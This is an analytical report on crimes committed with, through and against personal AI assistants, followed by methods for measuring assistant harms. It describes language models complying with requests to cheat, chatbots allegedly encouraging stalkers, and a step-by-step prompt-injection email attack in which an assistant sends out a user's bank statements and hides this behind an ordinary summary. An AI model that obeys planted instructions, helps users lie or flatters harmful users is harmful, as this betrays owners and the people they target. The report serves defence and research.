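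Agencies can also reduce the incentive to submit fake comments by giving less weight to the number of comments. Twenty thousand emails making the same argument add little to the first one except some evidence of how many people care, which a representative survey measures better. Someone who wanted to influence the decision would then need a new argument or real supporters.

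## Crime committed with, through and against personal AIs

AI can be involved in a crime in three ways. The owner of an assistant can use it to cheat, stalk or attack someone. Criminals can use AI to defraud or hack people who may never have used an assistant. An outsider can turn an assistant against its owner by planting instructions in something it reads or by stealing access to it.

### Cheating by delegation

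Many people pass up a profitable lie because they don't want to think of themselves as dishonest, but someone who tells an assistant to "get the best result" can profit from a lie without having to think about the lie. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which people see ten die rolls in private and each roll is reported for money, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Some people reported the rolls themselves, while others had a machine do it and chose how the machine should behave.

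| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them personally | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | about 75% |
| Chose the examples the machine learned from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Two experiments, with 597 and 801 people, had almost the same results. A person who writes a rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6" has to spell out the lie, whereas a person who turns a dial towards profit does not. Some people may have turned the dial without realising that the machine would have to misreport the roll.

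People instruct a personal AI in ordinary language, which can be as explicit as a rule or as vague as the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions for the same game, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as among people who had written rules. They did not ask for more cheating from a machine than from a human helper.

The AI helpers, however, complied far more often than the human ones. Köbis and colleagues gave the instructions to four language models and to people, whom they paid to comply. They also ran a second version, a tax game, in which participants could underreport their earnings to avoid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. Human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible. The models carried out about 95% in the die game and 60% in the tax game. Averaged over the two games, the models complied about 2.4 times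 as often.

An assistant removes a safeguard when it replaces someone, such as a bookkeeper or secretary, who might have refused to help with a crime. People who fill in their own tax returns never had that safeguard, but they may find it easier to cheat when an assistant writes the false figure for them.

The researchers also tried adding warnings, and the most effective was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that flatly prohibited misreporting die rolls. General reminders about honesty worked less well, but a developer cannot write a separate ban for every possible lie. The models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, so the compliance rates may not hold for current ones. But the newer models in the test were harder to restrain than GPT-4, the oldest. The stakes were also tiny, and people might be more careful with a real tax return.

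An assistant that handles refunds could raise the same problem. If the user tells it only to get the money back, it might falsely claim that a television arrived damaged. Asking the user to approve the message helps only if they read it, and some would rather not know what it says. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding designs that let people claim ignorance of what the machine will do. A refund tool could make the user state what was wrong with the television before it writes to the shop.

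### Stalkers with a chatbot

In March 2026 Brett Michael Dadig, a 31-year-old from Pennsylvania, pleaded guilty to stalking and threatening 11 women, several of whom worked at gyms. He turned up at their homes and workplaces, published their names and locations, and moved to another city when businesses banned him. According to the indictment, he relied on a chatbot's advice while doing this (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking*, 2026). Prosecutors alleged that he called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend", and that it encouraged him to visit more gyms to meet women and to keep making his threatening podcast (Court Watch, *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says*).

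Dadig's guilty plea establishes the stalking, but not how much the chatbot contributed to it, and he might have done the same without it. Still, the alleged advice is what one would expect from a sycophantic assistant that is told only the user's side. A man who describes himself as an entrepreneur with jealous critics will get different advice if he leaves out the court orders against him than if he mentions them.

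Chatbots can also write material for harassment campaigns. In a lawsuit filed in April 2026, a woman alleges that GPT-4o fed her former boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him write false clinical-style reports that portrayed her as disturbed and dangerous. He sent them to her family, friends, colleagues and clients, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026).

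James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, pleaded guilty to a campaign of threats and sexual images, some of them AI-generated. He had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*, so refusals by a single company would not have done much to stop him. Someone who only wants an image can keep trying products until one makes it, although someone looking for encouragement may stay with the assistant that already has their history.

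### What OpenAI knew before a school shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She also killed her mother and her 11-year-old brother. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

OpenAI told the Canadian government in a letter that its automated system had detected the account in June 2025 and passed it to human reviewers. They found no "credible and imminent planning", so the company closed the account but did not tell the police. *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026) adds that the system had flagged her conversations several times, and that employees debated whether to contact the police before the company's leadership decided against it. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, Van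 Rootselaar got round the ban with a second account, which OpenAI discovered only later.

It is less clear what ChatGPT told her. An amended lawsuit alleges that she played out the attack dozens of times in conversations with ChatGPT, and that it helped her make a gun part (CBS News, *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*). Teachers, students and a principal who survived have also sued, accusing OpenAI of a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). The province filed its own suit in September. Its attorney general said that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the provincial government (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026).

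OpenAI told the Canadian government, in a letter quoted by The Logic, that it would report the account to the police under its current rules. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will consider a referral. Global News reports that OpenAI had begun loosening its criteria "several months" before that letter, which suggests it changed them before the shooting. If so, it evidently did not apply the new criteria to this account, which it had already banned.

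A lower threshold will produce many more false alarms. Suppose 100 of a billion users are planning an attack, and a system flags 90 of them along with one in every 100,000 other users. It would flag about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in 100 flagged users would be a real attacker. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but they also have to recognise real cases, such as the one they reviewed in June 2025. A mistaken referral could bring the police to the home of a novelist, or of someone who had confided a violent thought to get help with it.

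Banning a user without telling anyone has a serious weakness too, because a determined person can open another account and the company may not connect it with the old warning signs. OpenAI has promised to get better at detecting people who return after a ban. There are also options between a ban and a call to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that in some sensitive cases the company may contact others who are better placed to help.

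### Fraud and impersonation

Investment fraud often begins with a text message or a match on a dating app. The criminal wins the victim's trust over weeks of conversation, then shows them false profits on a fake trading site to get larger payments. Organised groups in Southeast Asia run many of these schemes, using trafficked people as forced labour. A language model can write the same messages far more cheaply and hold thousands of conversations at once. Voice cloning, which imitates a particular person's speech, lets a caller pose as a grandchild in trouble or a company director who needs an urgent payment.

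The latest official American figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. In 2025 the center received 22,364 complaints classed as "AI related", with losses of $893 million.

| Type of fraud | Losses in AI-related complaints | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $632 million | $8.65 billion | 7.3% |
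| Business email (posing as a boss or supplier, for example) | $30 million | $3.05 billion | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $19 million | $2.13 billion | 0.9% |
| Romance and other false relationships | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $7 million | $798 million | 0.9% |
| All complaints, including other types | $893 million | $20.88 billion | 4.3% |

A complaint counts as AI related if it mentions artificial intelligence, even if nobody has established that the criminal used any. A fake investment in an "AI trading robot" would count even if people had written every message. But a complaint from a victim who never suspected that a model was writing their fiancé's messages would not count, because it would not mention AI. The true figure could therefore be much higher or somewhat lower than $893 million.

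The FBI may well be right that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. But the gap between the $632 million and total investment losses, which it cites as evidence, doesn't show this, because criminals could have carried out the other frauds without AI. Computers seized from scam centres would be better evidence, since they would show how many of the messages a model had written.

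The figures also don't show that AI makes each fraud more profitable. AI-related complaints had an average loss of about $40,000, almost twice the average for all complaints. But among complaints the FBI sorted by type, investment fraud, where losses are large, made up about a third of the AI-related ones and about a tenth overall. Within investment fraud, the average losses were much closer, at about $145,000 for AI-related complaints and $118,000 for all complaints. There is also little sign that AI fraud hits older people unusually hard, since victims over 60 reported 39% of AI-related losses and 37% of all losses.

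### Attacks by AI agents

On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, attackers were giving AI agents software that security teams had designed to test their own defences. The agents work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little, but they are noisy, which makes them easy to detect for now.

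The NCSC believes that none of the weaknesses being exploited are new, and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. But agents can find mistakes much faster. A forgotten password on an obscure server might once have been safe for years, and an agent can now find it in minutes. The NCSC's technology chief for architecture expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

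The NCSC did not publish a count, so the size of the rise is unknown. Three weeks earlier, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the growing number of software flaws that companies were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The rise therefore either began recently or became visible only recently.

These attacks mostly target organisations, but those organisations hold people's data. A criminal who steals a shop's customer records can use them to write a more convincing message to each customer.

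### Turning an assistant against its owner

A language model receives its system prompt, its user's request and the web page it is reading as one long text. Training teaches it to obey its operator and user, and to treat the page as information only. Nothing guarantees that it always will. Hidden instructions exploit this weakness. An attack through email could work as follows:

1. A criminal sends what looks like a delivery notice, with extra text addressed to any assistant that reads it.
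2. The user asks their assistant to summarise the morning's messages.
3. The model mistakes the extra text for a command and looks up the user's bank statements.
4. It sends them to the criminal from the user's own account, and gives the user an ordinary summary.

The attack needs an assistant that reads text from strangers, has access to private data, and can send information out or take other actions. The programmer Simon Willison calls a similar combination the "lethal trifecta". An attacker can't steal data that the assistant can't access or send out. But an assistant that manages someone's email needs all three abilities to be useful.

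Even an assistant that obeys only one hidden instruction in 100 has about a 41% chance of obeying at least one within a year if it receives one a week (1 − 0.99⁵²). Criminals can also send the same text to a million people for almost nothing. If many of those people's assistants use the same model, wording that works on one will probably work on others.

Stealing access is simpler. A thief who takes over an assistant connected to someone's email, calendar and bank may not need to break into each account separately. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC and its partner agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States warn against giving agents overly broad access, and add that problems are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review.

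Several incidents in early 2026 involved OpenClaw, the software behind the agents on Moltbook. The security company Koi Security found more than 300 malicious add-ons in OpenClaw's public marketplace, many designed to install programs that steal passwords. Another company, Wiz, found that Moltbook had left its database open, exposing about 1.5 million keys that outsiders could have used to take over agents' accounts on the site. People also used Moltbook to spread hidden instructions to other people's agents, and ordinary companies have used hidden instructions to plant favourable memories in assistants. These incidents don't show how many owners lost money.

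The safest designs limit what an assistant can do after it has read something untrusted. One part of the system could read an email and pass on only a short summary, while another part, which never sees the original, can send messages and make payments. Requiring users to approve payments, as OpenAI does for its dots, also blocks the most direct theft. It would not stop an assistant from leaking a medical record, and people who approve twenty harmless requests a day may not look closely at the next one.

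### Which crimes need the least from an assistant

Criminals can commit fraud with any model that writes or speaks convincingly, even if the victim has no AI assistant. They can use openly available models, so they don't have to wait for a company's next product. This is why AI-related fraud already appears in official loss figures.

An AI can also encourage a stalker or an attacker through conversation alone, though memory helps, and more than a billion people have access to such AIs. The number of cases depends mostly on how many users are already dangerous. Delegated cheating is possible wherever assistants write claims, applications and reports. It could already be common without anyone knowing, because each lie looks like an ordinary document and neither the user nor the assistant has a reason to report it.

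Serious theft through hidden instructions needs an assistant that can use accounts without close supervision. Fewer than one in twelve ChatGPT users can have a dot, so this crime is likely to come later than the others. It could then grow quickly, because each new permission owners grant their assistants makes the same hidden text more valuable to a criminal.

### Assistants that spot fraud

An assistant can also protect its owner from fraud. Someone who receives an urgent message from "the bank" can ask the assistant whether it looks genuine, at any hour and without embarrassment. Investment fraud leaves time to ask, since victims often make several payments over weeks. The FBI's Operation Level Up, in which agents contact people who appear to be caught in a cryptocurrency scam, has prevented an estimated $500 million in losses since 2024. This suggests that warnings can work even after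 someone has started paying.

But the people most in need of a warning may not ask for one. A woman who believes she is engaged will ask her assistant how to transfer money abroad without asking whether her fiancé is real. A sycophantic assistant might help her write him a loving message to go with the payment. A useful one would have to raise the possibility of fraud itself, for example by pointing out that she has never met him and that he has asked for money three times.

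False alarms matter less here than in referrals to the police, because they usually lead to an unnecessary question rather than a visit from an officer. But an assistant can notice the pattern only if it sees the messages and the payments, and that access also exposes it to hidden instructions. A fraud checker could avoid much of this danger if it were allowed to read messages and warn its owner, but not to send messages or move money.

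## How to tell which problem arises first

A problem can be the first that assistants make possible, the first that somebody has a reason to cause, the first to do serious harm, or the first that anybody notices. To rank the problems, researchers therefore need four dates for each:

- Possible: existing assistants could produce the harm.
- Motive and means: someone who can reach the users would gain from it and can afford it.
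- Harm: the damage passes a threshold that researchers fixed before looking at the data.
- Notice: someone outside establishes that the harm is happening.

The date when an AI could first cause a problem and the date when someone has a motive to use it that way can be years apart. ChatGPT could have praised a sponsor's mattress in 2022, but OpenAI didn't sell advertising in it until February 2026. Users can lose skills without anyone intending it, so the relevant motive in that case is the user's wish to finish tasks sooner.

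The date when a problem counts as having arisen depends on how much harm is required. Reported losses in FBI complaints that mentioned AI were $893 million in 2025. AI-related crime had therefore arisen by 2025 if the threshold is $500 million a year, but not if it is $1 billion. Anyone who picks the threshold after seeing the figure can put crime almost anywhere in the order.

The apparent order is distorted most by how much easier some problems are to notice than others. People who lose their savings usually find out, and some complain, but someone whose opinion of a tax has drifted over a year probably regards the new opinion as their own and has nothing to report. Suppose an assistant's owner instructs it in January to favour one party, which shifts one vote in a hundred by June, and a gang starts cloning voices in September. The police hear about the gang in October, but nobody hears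 about the votes until an employee leaks the instruction three years later. Until then, fraud appears to have come first in every count of known cases.

Even fraud can take years to enter the public record. In September 2026 prosecutors in Taipei indicted 57 people over a romance scam that allegedly used voice-changing software and took at least NT$900 million (about $28 million) from more than 20,000 people. The gang had started in 2022, but the case didn't reach the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses, until November 2026.

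### What to look for

The table gives an early sign of each problem and a result that would count against it. Without the last column, someone convinced that a problem exists could dismiss a year with no sign of it by saying that the harm is still hidden.

| Problem | Earliest sign | Who holds the data | Comparison group | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political manipulation | Answers shift towards one side after a change of instructions | Developer; auditors can collect answers | Similar voters who use another assistant | Users' opinions and votes move no differently, in a sample large enough to show it |
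| Commercial steering | Users pay more for comparable goods | AI company, shops, card issuers | Users who don't yet get ads or sponsored answers | Prices paid and goods returned change equally in both groups |
| Polarisation | Answers to supporters of different parties grow further apart | Auditors, survey firms | People assigned by chance to no assistant, or one without memory | The parties end up no further apart with an assistant |
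| Distraction and attachment | People stay longer than they meant to, or are distressed when a model goes | AI company | Users for whom the company switches off follow-up offers at random | Those users spend just as long, or are less satisfied the next day |
| Withdrawal | Fewer calls, visits and requests for help | Users, through diaries | People assigned by chance to stop using AI | Contact with others does not rise when people stop |
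| Loss of skill | Worse work without the assistant | Schools, hospitals, employers | People who never had the assistant | Both groups do equally well unaided |
| Mobs | Many users act on the same advice within hours | AI companies, banks, public agencies | Customers or residents who don't use assistants | Users' actions are no more bunched in time than other people's |
| Crime | Victims' complaints, or AI-written scripts on seized computers | Police, banks, AI companies | Kinds of fraud in which AI helps little | AI's share of fraud grows but total losses do not |

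Total losses matter in the last row because a gang that replaces its staff with a language model may steal no more than before. Switching off follow-up offers would test only for distraction, so a company would also have to track the same users' relationships and wellbeing to find out whether attachment did harm.

### What incident databases count

The most visible evidence comes from databases built on news reports. By late November 2026, the OECD's monitor listed about 19,400 AI incidents and hazards. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, writes that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the 2025 count had passed the 2024 total by October.

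A rising count can have three causes:

reported incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate growth in chatbot use from changes in how often chatbots fail. They do this for one harm, in which a chatbot encourages suicide or self-harm or fails to discourage it. They first estimated how many Americans used chatbots each week, which rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They multiplied this by 0.15%, OpenAI's estimate of the share of weekly users whose conversations show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and then by the share of replies that fell short in OpenAI's tests, which dropped from about 60% to 8% as newer models arrived.

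| United States | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad reply | 60% | 33% | nearly halved |

These estimates are rough. The 0.15% dates from October 2025 and covers only ChatGPT, but the researchers applied it to every month and every company, so the second row grows only because the number of users does. The 60% comes from deliberately difficult test conversations and is probably too high for ordinary ones. Their simulation gives a 59% chance that use rose while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% chance that both rose. In the remaining cases it finds no clear trend. Still, reported cases could evidently have risen sixfold even if assistants became safer per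 conversation.

The share of harms that get reported also changes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, observes that journalists report more incidents when AI is in the news, but may stop covering individual failures once AI becomes routine. The study suggests that growing underreporting is probably the larger effect. The AI incidents that the OECD tracks have fallen as a share of all AI news, which could mean that AI is getting safer or only that other AI news has grown faster.

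Incident counts also depend on what editors search for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July 2026. The largest groups were scams and impersonation, with 27, and political influence, with 25. Fourteen of those 25 concern Kosovo, because Atherton had gone back through the local press looking for cases that foreign media had missed. Another 11 entries involve chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice, and at least eight of these describe events from 2024 or 2025. A graph of new entries by month would show an election crisis in Kosovo and a summer rise in chatbot harms, partly because of what one editor had read.

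*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that coverage also favours large companies that operate in English. Coverage of slow harms is poorest. Mengesha and colleagues warn that news-based databases over-represent sudden, dramatic events and miss chronic ones. Classification can also obscure a slow harm that does reach the news. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 1,331 incidents involving children, including the case of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. It recorded the harm as loss of life and the failure as the chatbot's misleadingly human design. If the boy had lived, his months of dependence would probably not have been recorded at all.

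### Logs, panels, test accounts and removal

An AI company's logs cover every user, including those who never complain, so they are the best source on exposure. But the company decides what to look for. A company that spends more on detecting abuse will report more of it, and a change in the detection software can look like a change in behaviour. The logs also end when the user closes the app, so they can show that an assistant recommended a candidate but not how the user voted.

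Panels follow the same people over time, so they can show what happens after people start using an AI. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) tracks 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly, and compares each with households that had not yet started but later did. Searches on conventional search engines rose briefly when a household started, then declined. The study does not conclude that ChatGPT caused the decline, since another change, such as a new job, may have led people both to take up an assistant and to search less. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reduces this problem by grouping households by their browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the habits used to group them cannot be a result of using it.

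Panels that rely on questionnaires can measure opinions, friendships and loneliness, but people misremember, and many drop out, as most participants did in the year-long survey of Character.AI users. Those whose lives have changed most may be the most likely to drop out.

Auditors with test accounts can observe an assistant's behaviour without the company's help, but they need many conversations to find rare behaviour. In the eight-week stealth experiment, the assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. At that rate, an auditor would need 87 realistic conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.966⁸⁷), and many more to show that the assistant always argued for the same side. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* adds that an owner who pushed a general left-wing or right-wing line would be easier to catch, because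 the slant would affect answers on many subjects.

Removal experiments test what people can no longer do or bear without an assistant. They tend to miss the most dependent users, who are the least likely to agree to stop. When a company withdraws a model, willing and unwilling users both lose it, but there is usually no comparison group. The company could create one by retiring the model on randomly assigned dates for different users.

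### How many people a study needs

A study that finds "no significant effect" may simply have been too small. To compare two equal groups, researchers need roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each, where d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. Stealth persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the eight-week experiment. For an effect of that size, n is 2 × 7.85 / 0.00116, or about 13,600 people per group.

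With 200 people per group, researchers have only about a 6% chance of detecting such an effect, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm. Their study would reliably detect only effects of 0.28 or more, eight times as large. It could also exaggerate the effect, because an estimate has to reach about 0.20 to count as significant. If journals published only the significant results, readers would see an effect at least six times its true size.

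Researchers need far fewer people if they measure opinions beforehand, because they can then compare each person's later answers with their earlier ones. The eight-week experiment compared 2,566 people at the end, and its estimate had a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.018. Without the earlier measurements, the standard error would have been about 0.040. Chance errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the earlier measurements reduced the error about as much as recruiting five times as many people would have. They cut the number of people needed per group from 13,600 to roughly 2,800.

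Even so, the experiment was slightly too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it found. With a standard error of 0.018, the usual two-sided test had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05, but only about an even chance of detecting one of 0.034. The experiment's seven weekly surveys, which used a single question, gave estimates between −0.020 and 0.023, none distinguishable from zero.

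Rare harms also need large samples, because few people in any group experience them. Suppose 0.15% of people become severely attached to an assistant in a year, and a new feature doubles that to 0.30%. Researchers would need about 15,700 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. But an experiment with a few hundred people can show that copying answers makes people worse at fractions. Researchers may therefore notice loss of skill before political influence, even if both began at the same time.

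### A natural experiment with advertisements

Researchers rarely get to decide who sees ads, but they could compare Australia with Singapore, because ChatGPT ads launched in Australia about five months earlier. The ads reached Australia, Canada and New Zealand on 16 April 2026, according to TechWyse's *ChatGPT Ads Go Live in Canada, Australia, and New Zealand* (2026). They began to arrive in Singapore and six other Asian markets on 23 September, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to Southeast Asia and Taiwan*.

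A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change in one place with the change in another:

effect of ads = (Australia after − Australia before) − (Singapore after − Singapore before)

Suppose researchers list the brands that had already advertised in ChatGPT in the United States, and measure those brands' share of users' purchases. After ads launch in Australia but not Singapore, the share rises from 20% to 23% in Australia and from 18% to 19.5% in Singapore. The estimated effect of the ads is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 percentage points, half the rise in Australia. The researchers should finalise the list before the Australian launch, because a company may start advertising when it has a better product, and the product would then make the ads look effective.

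The estimate's most important assumption is that the two countries would have changed equally without ads. This may not hold, because OpenAI did not choose the order of countries at random. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, argues that the choice of markets for the next wave was "a measurement decision", since Britain and Japan have mature systems for verifying digital advertising. Online shopping may also be growing faster in such countries. To test the assumption, researchers can check whether purchases moved in parallel before April. They can also run the analysis as if the ads had arrived in January, to see whether the method finds an effect before there were any ads.

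*Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) shows why to check whether two groups were moving in parallel before comparing their growth. The study measures whether editing web pages for AI assistants brings in more visitors from ChatGPT. From January to May 2026, visits grew 6.1-fold for the edited pages and 3.5-fold for the others, so the edited pages grew 1.75 times as much. But the two groups were not moving in parallel at the start, since the ratio of visits between them had jumped from 1.9 to 4.7 in the month before. The 1.75 could include whatever caused that jump.

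The advertising on offer must also be roughly the same in every country. In May, American advertisers could reach people who had not logged in and could buy ads without OpenAI's help, options that were not available in all the other countries, according to Digiday's *‘Expand thoughtfully’*. An average over all countries would therefore mix strong and weak versions of ChatGPT advertising. Advertisers may also pay for ChatGPT ads by cutting their spending on Google, in which case a brand's total sales might not rise even though its ChatGPT ads worked. Two countries are too few to compare, even with data on millions of purchases, because a postal strike or a tax change in one of them would look like an effect of advertising.

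Researchers can add countries, but should compare each new one only with countries that don't have ads yet. If the effect of ads grows over time, a country that has had them for months is still changing because of them, so it is a poor baseline. Few countries are left for this comparison, since OpenAI had extended ads to 89 by 21 October. Researchers can also use subscribers to the more expensive plans as a comparison group, because OpenAI shows them no ads in any country. If purchases changed among Australians on the free plan but not among those on the more expensive plans, a postal strike could not explain the difference. Researchers would have to group people by the plan they had before ads launched, since some upgrade to avoid them.

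An advertiser's sales may rise because buyers have found something they like better, so a rise alone doesn't show harm. To test for steering at the user's expense, researchers need each purchase's date, country, product and price, the price of comparable goods that day, and whether the buyer returned the product. They also need to know whether the buyer used ChatGPT, on which plan, and which ads appeared. This information is split among companies. Card issuers usually know the shop but not the product, the shop doesn't have the ChatGPT conversation, and OpenAI may not know what the person bought.

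A panel of volunteers could link these records. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026), from the company Scrunch AI, already links people's web browsing to their chats with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in two countries. It compares each person's visits to a brand after an assistant's reply with their visits two to four weeks earlier. However, it measures page views rather than purchases, and the company does not disclose the size of its panel. A volunteer panel would need to be large, because advertising that earns about a dollar a year per user probably changes only a small part of what the average user buys. An effect would be easier to see among people who had asked ChatGPT about a product.

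### What earlier writers expected

In the 2021 essay *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes estimated the chances that different kinds of persuasive AI would arrive at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods. Barnes gave a 30% chance to a companion that influences its user about as much as an opinionated partner would, and 30% to an assistant that people trust more than their friends on questions they cannot check themselves. An AI that half of people would trust above all other sources after talking to it, despite being warned that it might lie, got 15%. Barnes called these "very made-up numbers".

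The essay also describes how the world might look five years later, which is now. In its pessimistic version, almost all teenagers try a romantic chatbot, 30% of young single people regularly use one, and marketers pay for companions to promote their products. By 2025 about three-quarters of American teenagers had tried an AI companion, but that figure includes non-romantic ones. Advertising did arrive, though ChatGPT labels its ads and shows them beside the answer. In Barnes's central version, assistants learn from users' feedback to give strong arguments for what the user already thinks and weak ones for the other side. Conlon and Schwardmann found a milder bias of this kind in 2026, and it did not polarise opposing groups.

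Google DeepMind's researchers listed a wider range of problems in 2024. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2026) summarises their list, which includes influence that benefits developers or third parties, emotional and material dependence, declining social connection, malicious use and attacks on the assistants themselves. The list includes most of the problems that researchers have since measured, but as summarised it has no dates or ranking, so events could hardly contradict it. Its most useful point for timing is that developers mostly tested models in isolation, which left an "evaluation gap" because many of these harms arise between a model and its users, or among many users at once.

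Fraud has dominated the databases' records since then. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to sort the AI Incident Database's entries, attributed 35% of all incidents, and 57% of those from 2025, to malicious actors. About three-quarters of the incidents with malicious actors were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The sorting needs more checking, because a pilot described in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared the model with experts on only ten reports. But Atherton's own groupings also put scams first.

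Neither of Barnes's darker five-year scenarios mentions fraud, which is understandable in an essay about ideology. The incident record isn't evidence against the essay, because successful persuasion would seldom be reported in the news. Most of the recorded fraud can also be committed without a personal AI. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, systems that generate video, voices or images account for around half of all reported incidents. Of the 148 incidents added from May to July, only 22 are classed under chatbots or agents, the two groups closest to personal AIs. Bengio and colleagues find that criminal use of AI-generated content is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited.

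### Whether outsiders can check

Existing reporting laws will fill few of these gaps. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, while providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems report to national authorities. According to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody is required to combine or publish the reports, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would consider serious. A slow change in users' opinions or friendships would be hard to fit into any definition that requires an incident.

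California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply only to a handful of leading developers. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, and don't require public disclosure. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with compulsory reporting specific to AI as of May 2026. The EU also requires some providers to monitor their systems after release, but it doesn't specify how to analyse the results, so two companies' measurements of emotional dependence may not be comparable.

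Outsiders can already audit answers, run removal experiments and ask volunteers for their chat histories. They cannot find out how many people received a particular answer, or whether an instruction applied only to some users, unless the company tells them. A company could share much of this information without revealing anyone's conversations. It could publish monthly counts of users and of conversations on politics, shopping and personal relationships, along with the dates on which it changed its system prompts and detection methods. It could also withhold ads or memory from a small random group of users and let outside researchers survey those who consent. A regulator would have to require such an experiment before a feature reaches everyone, because afterwards no unexposed users would remain for comparison.
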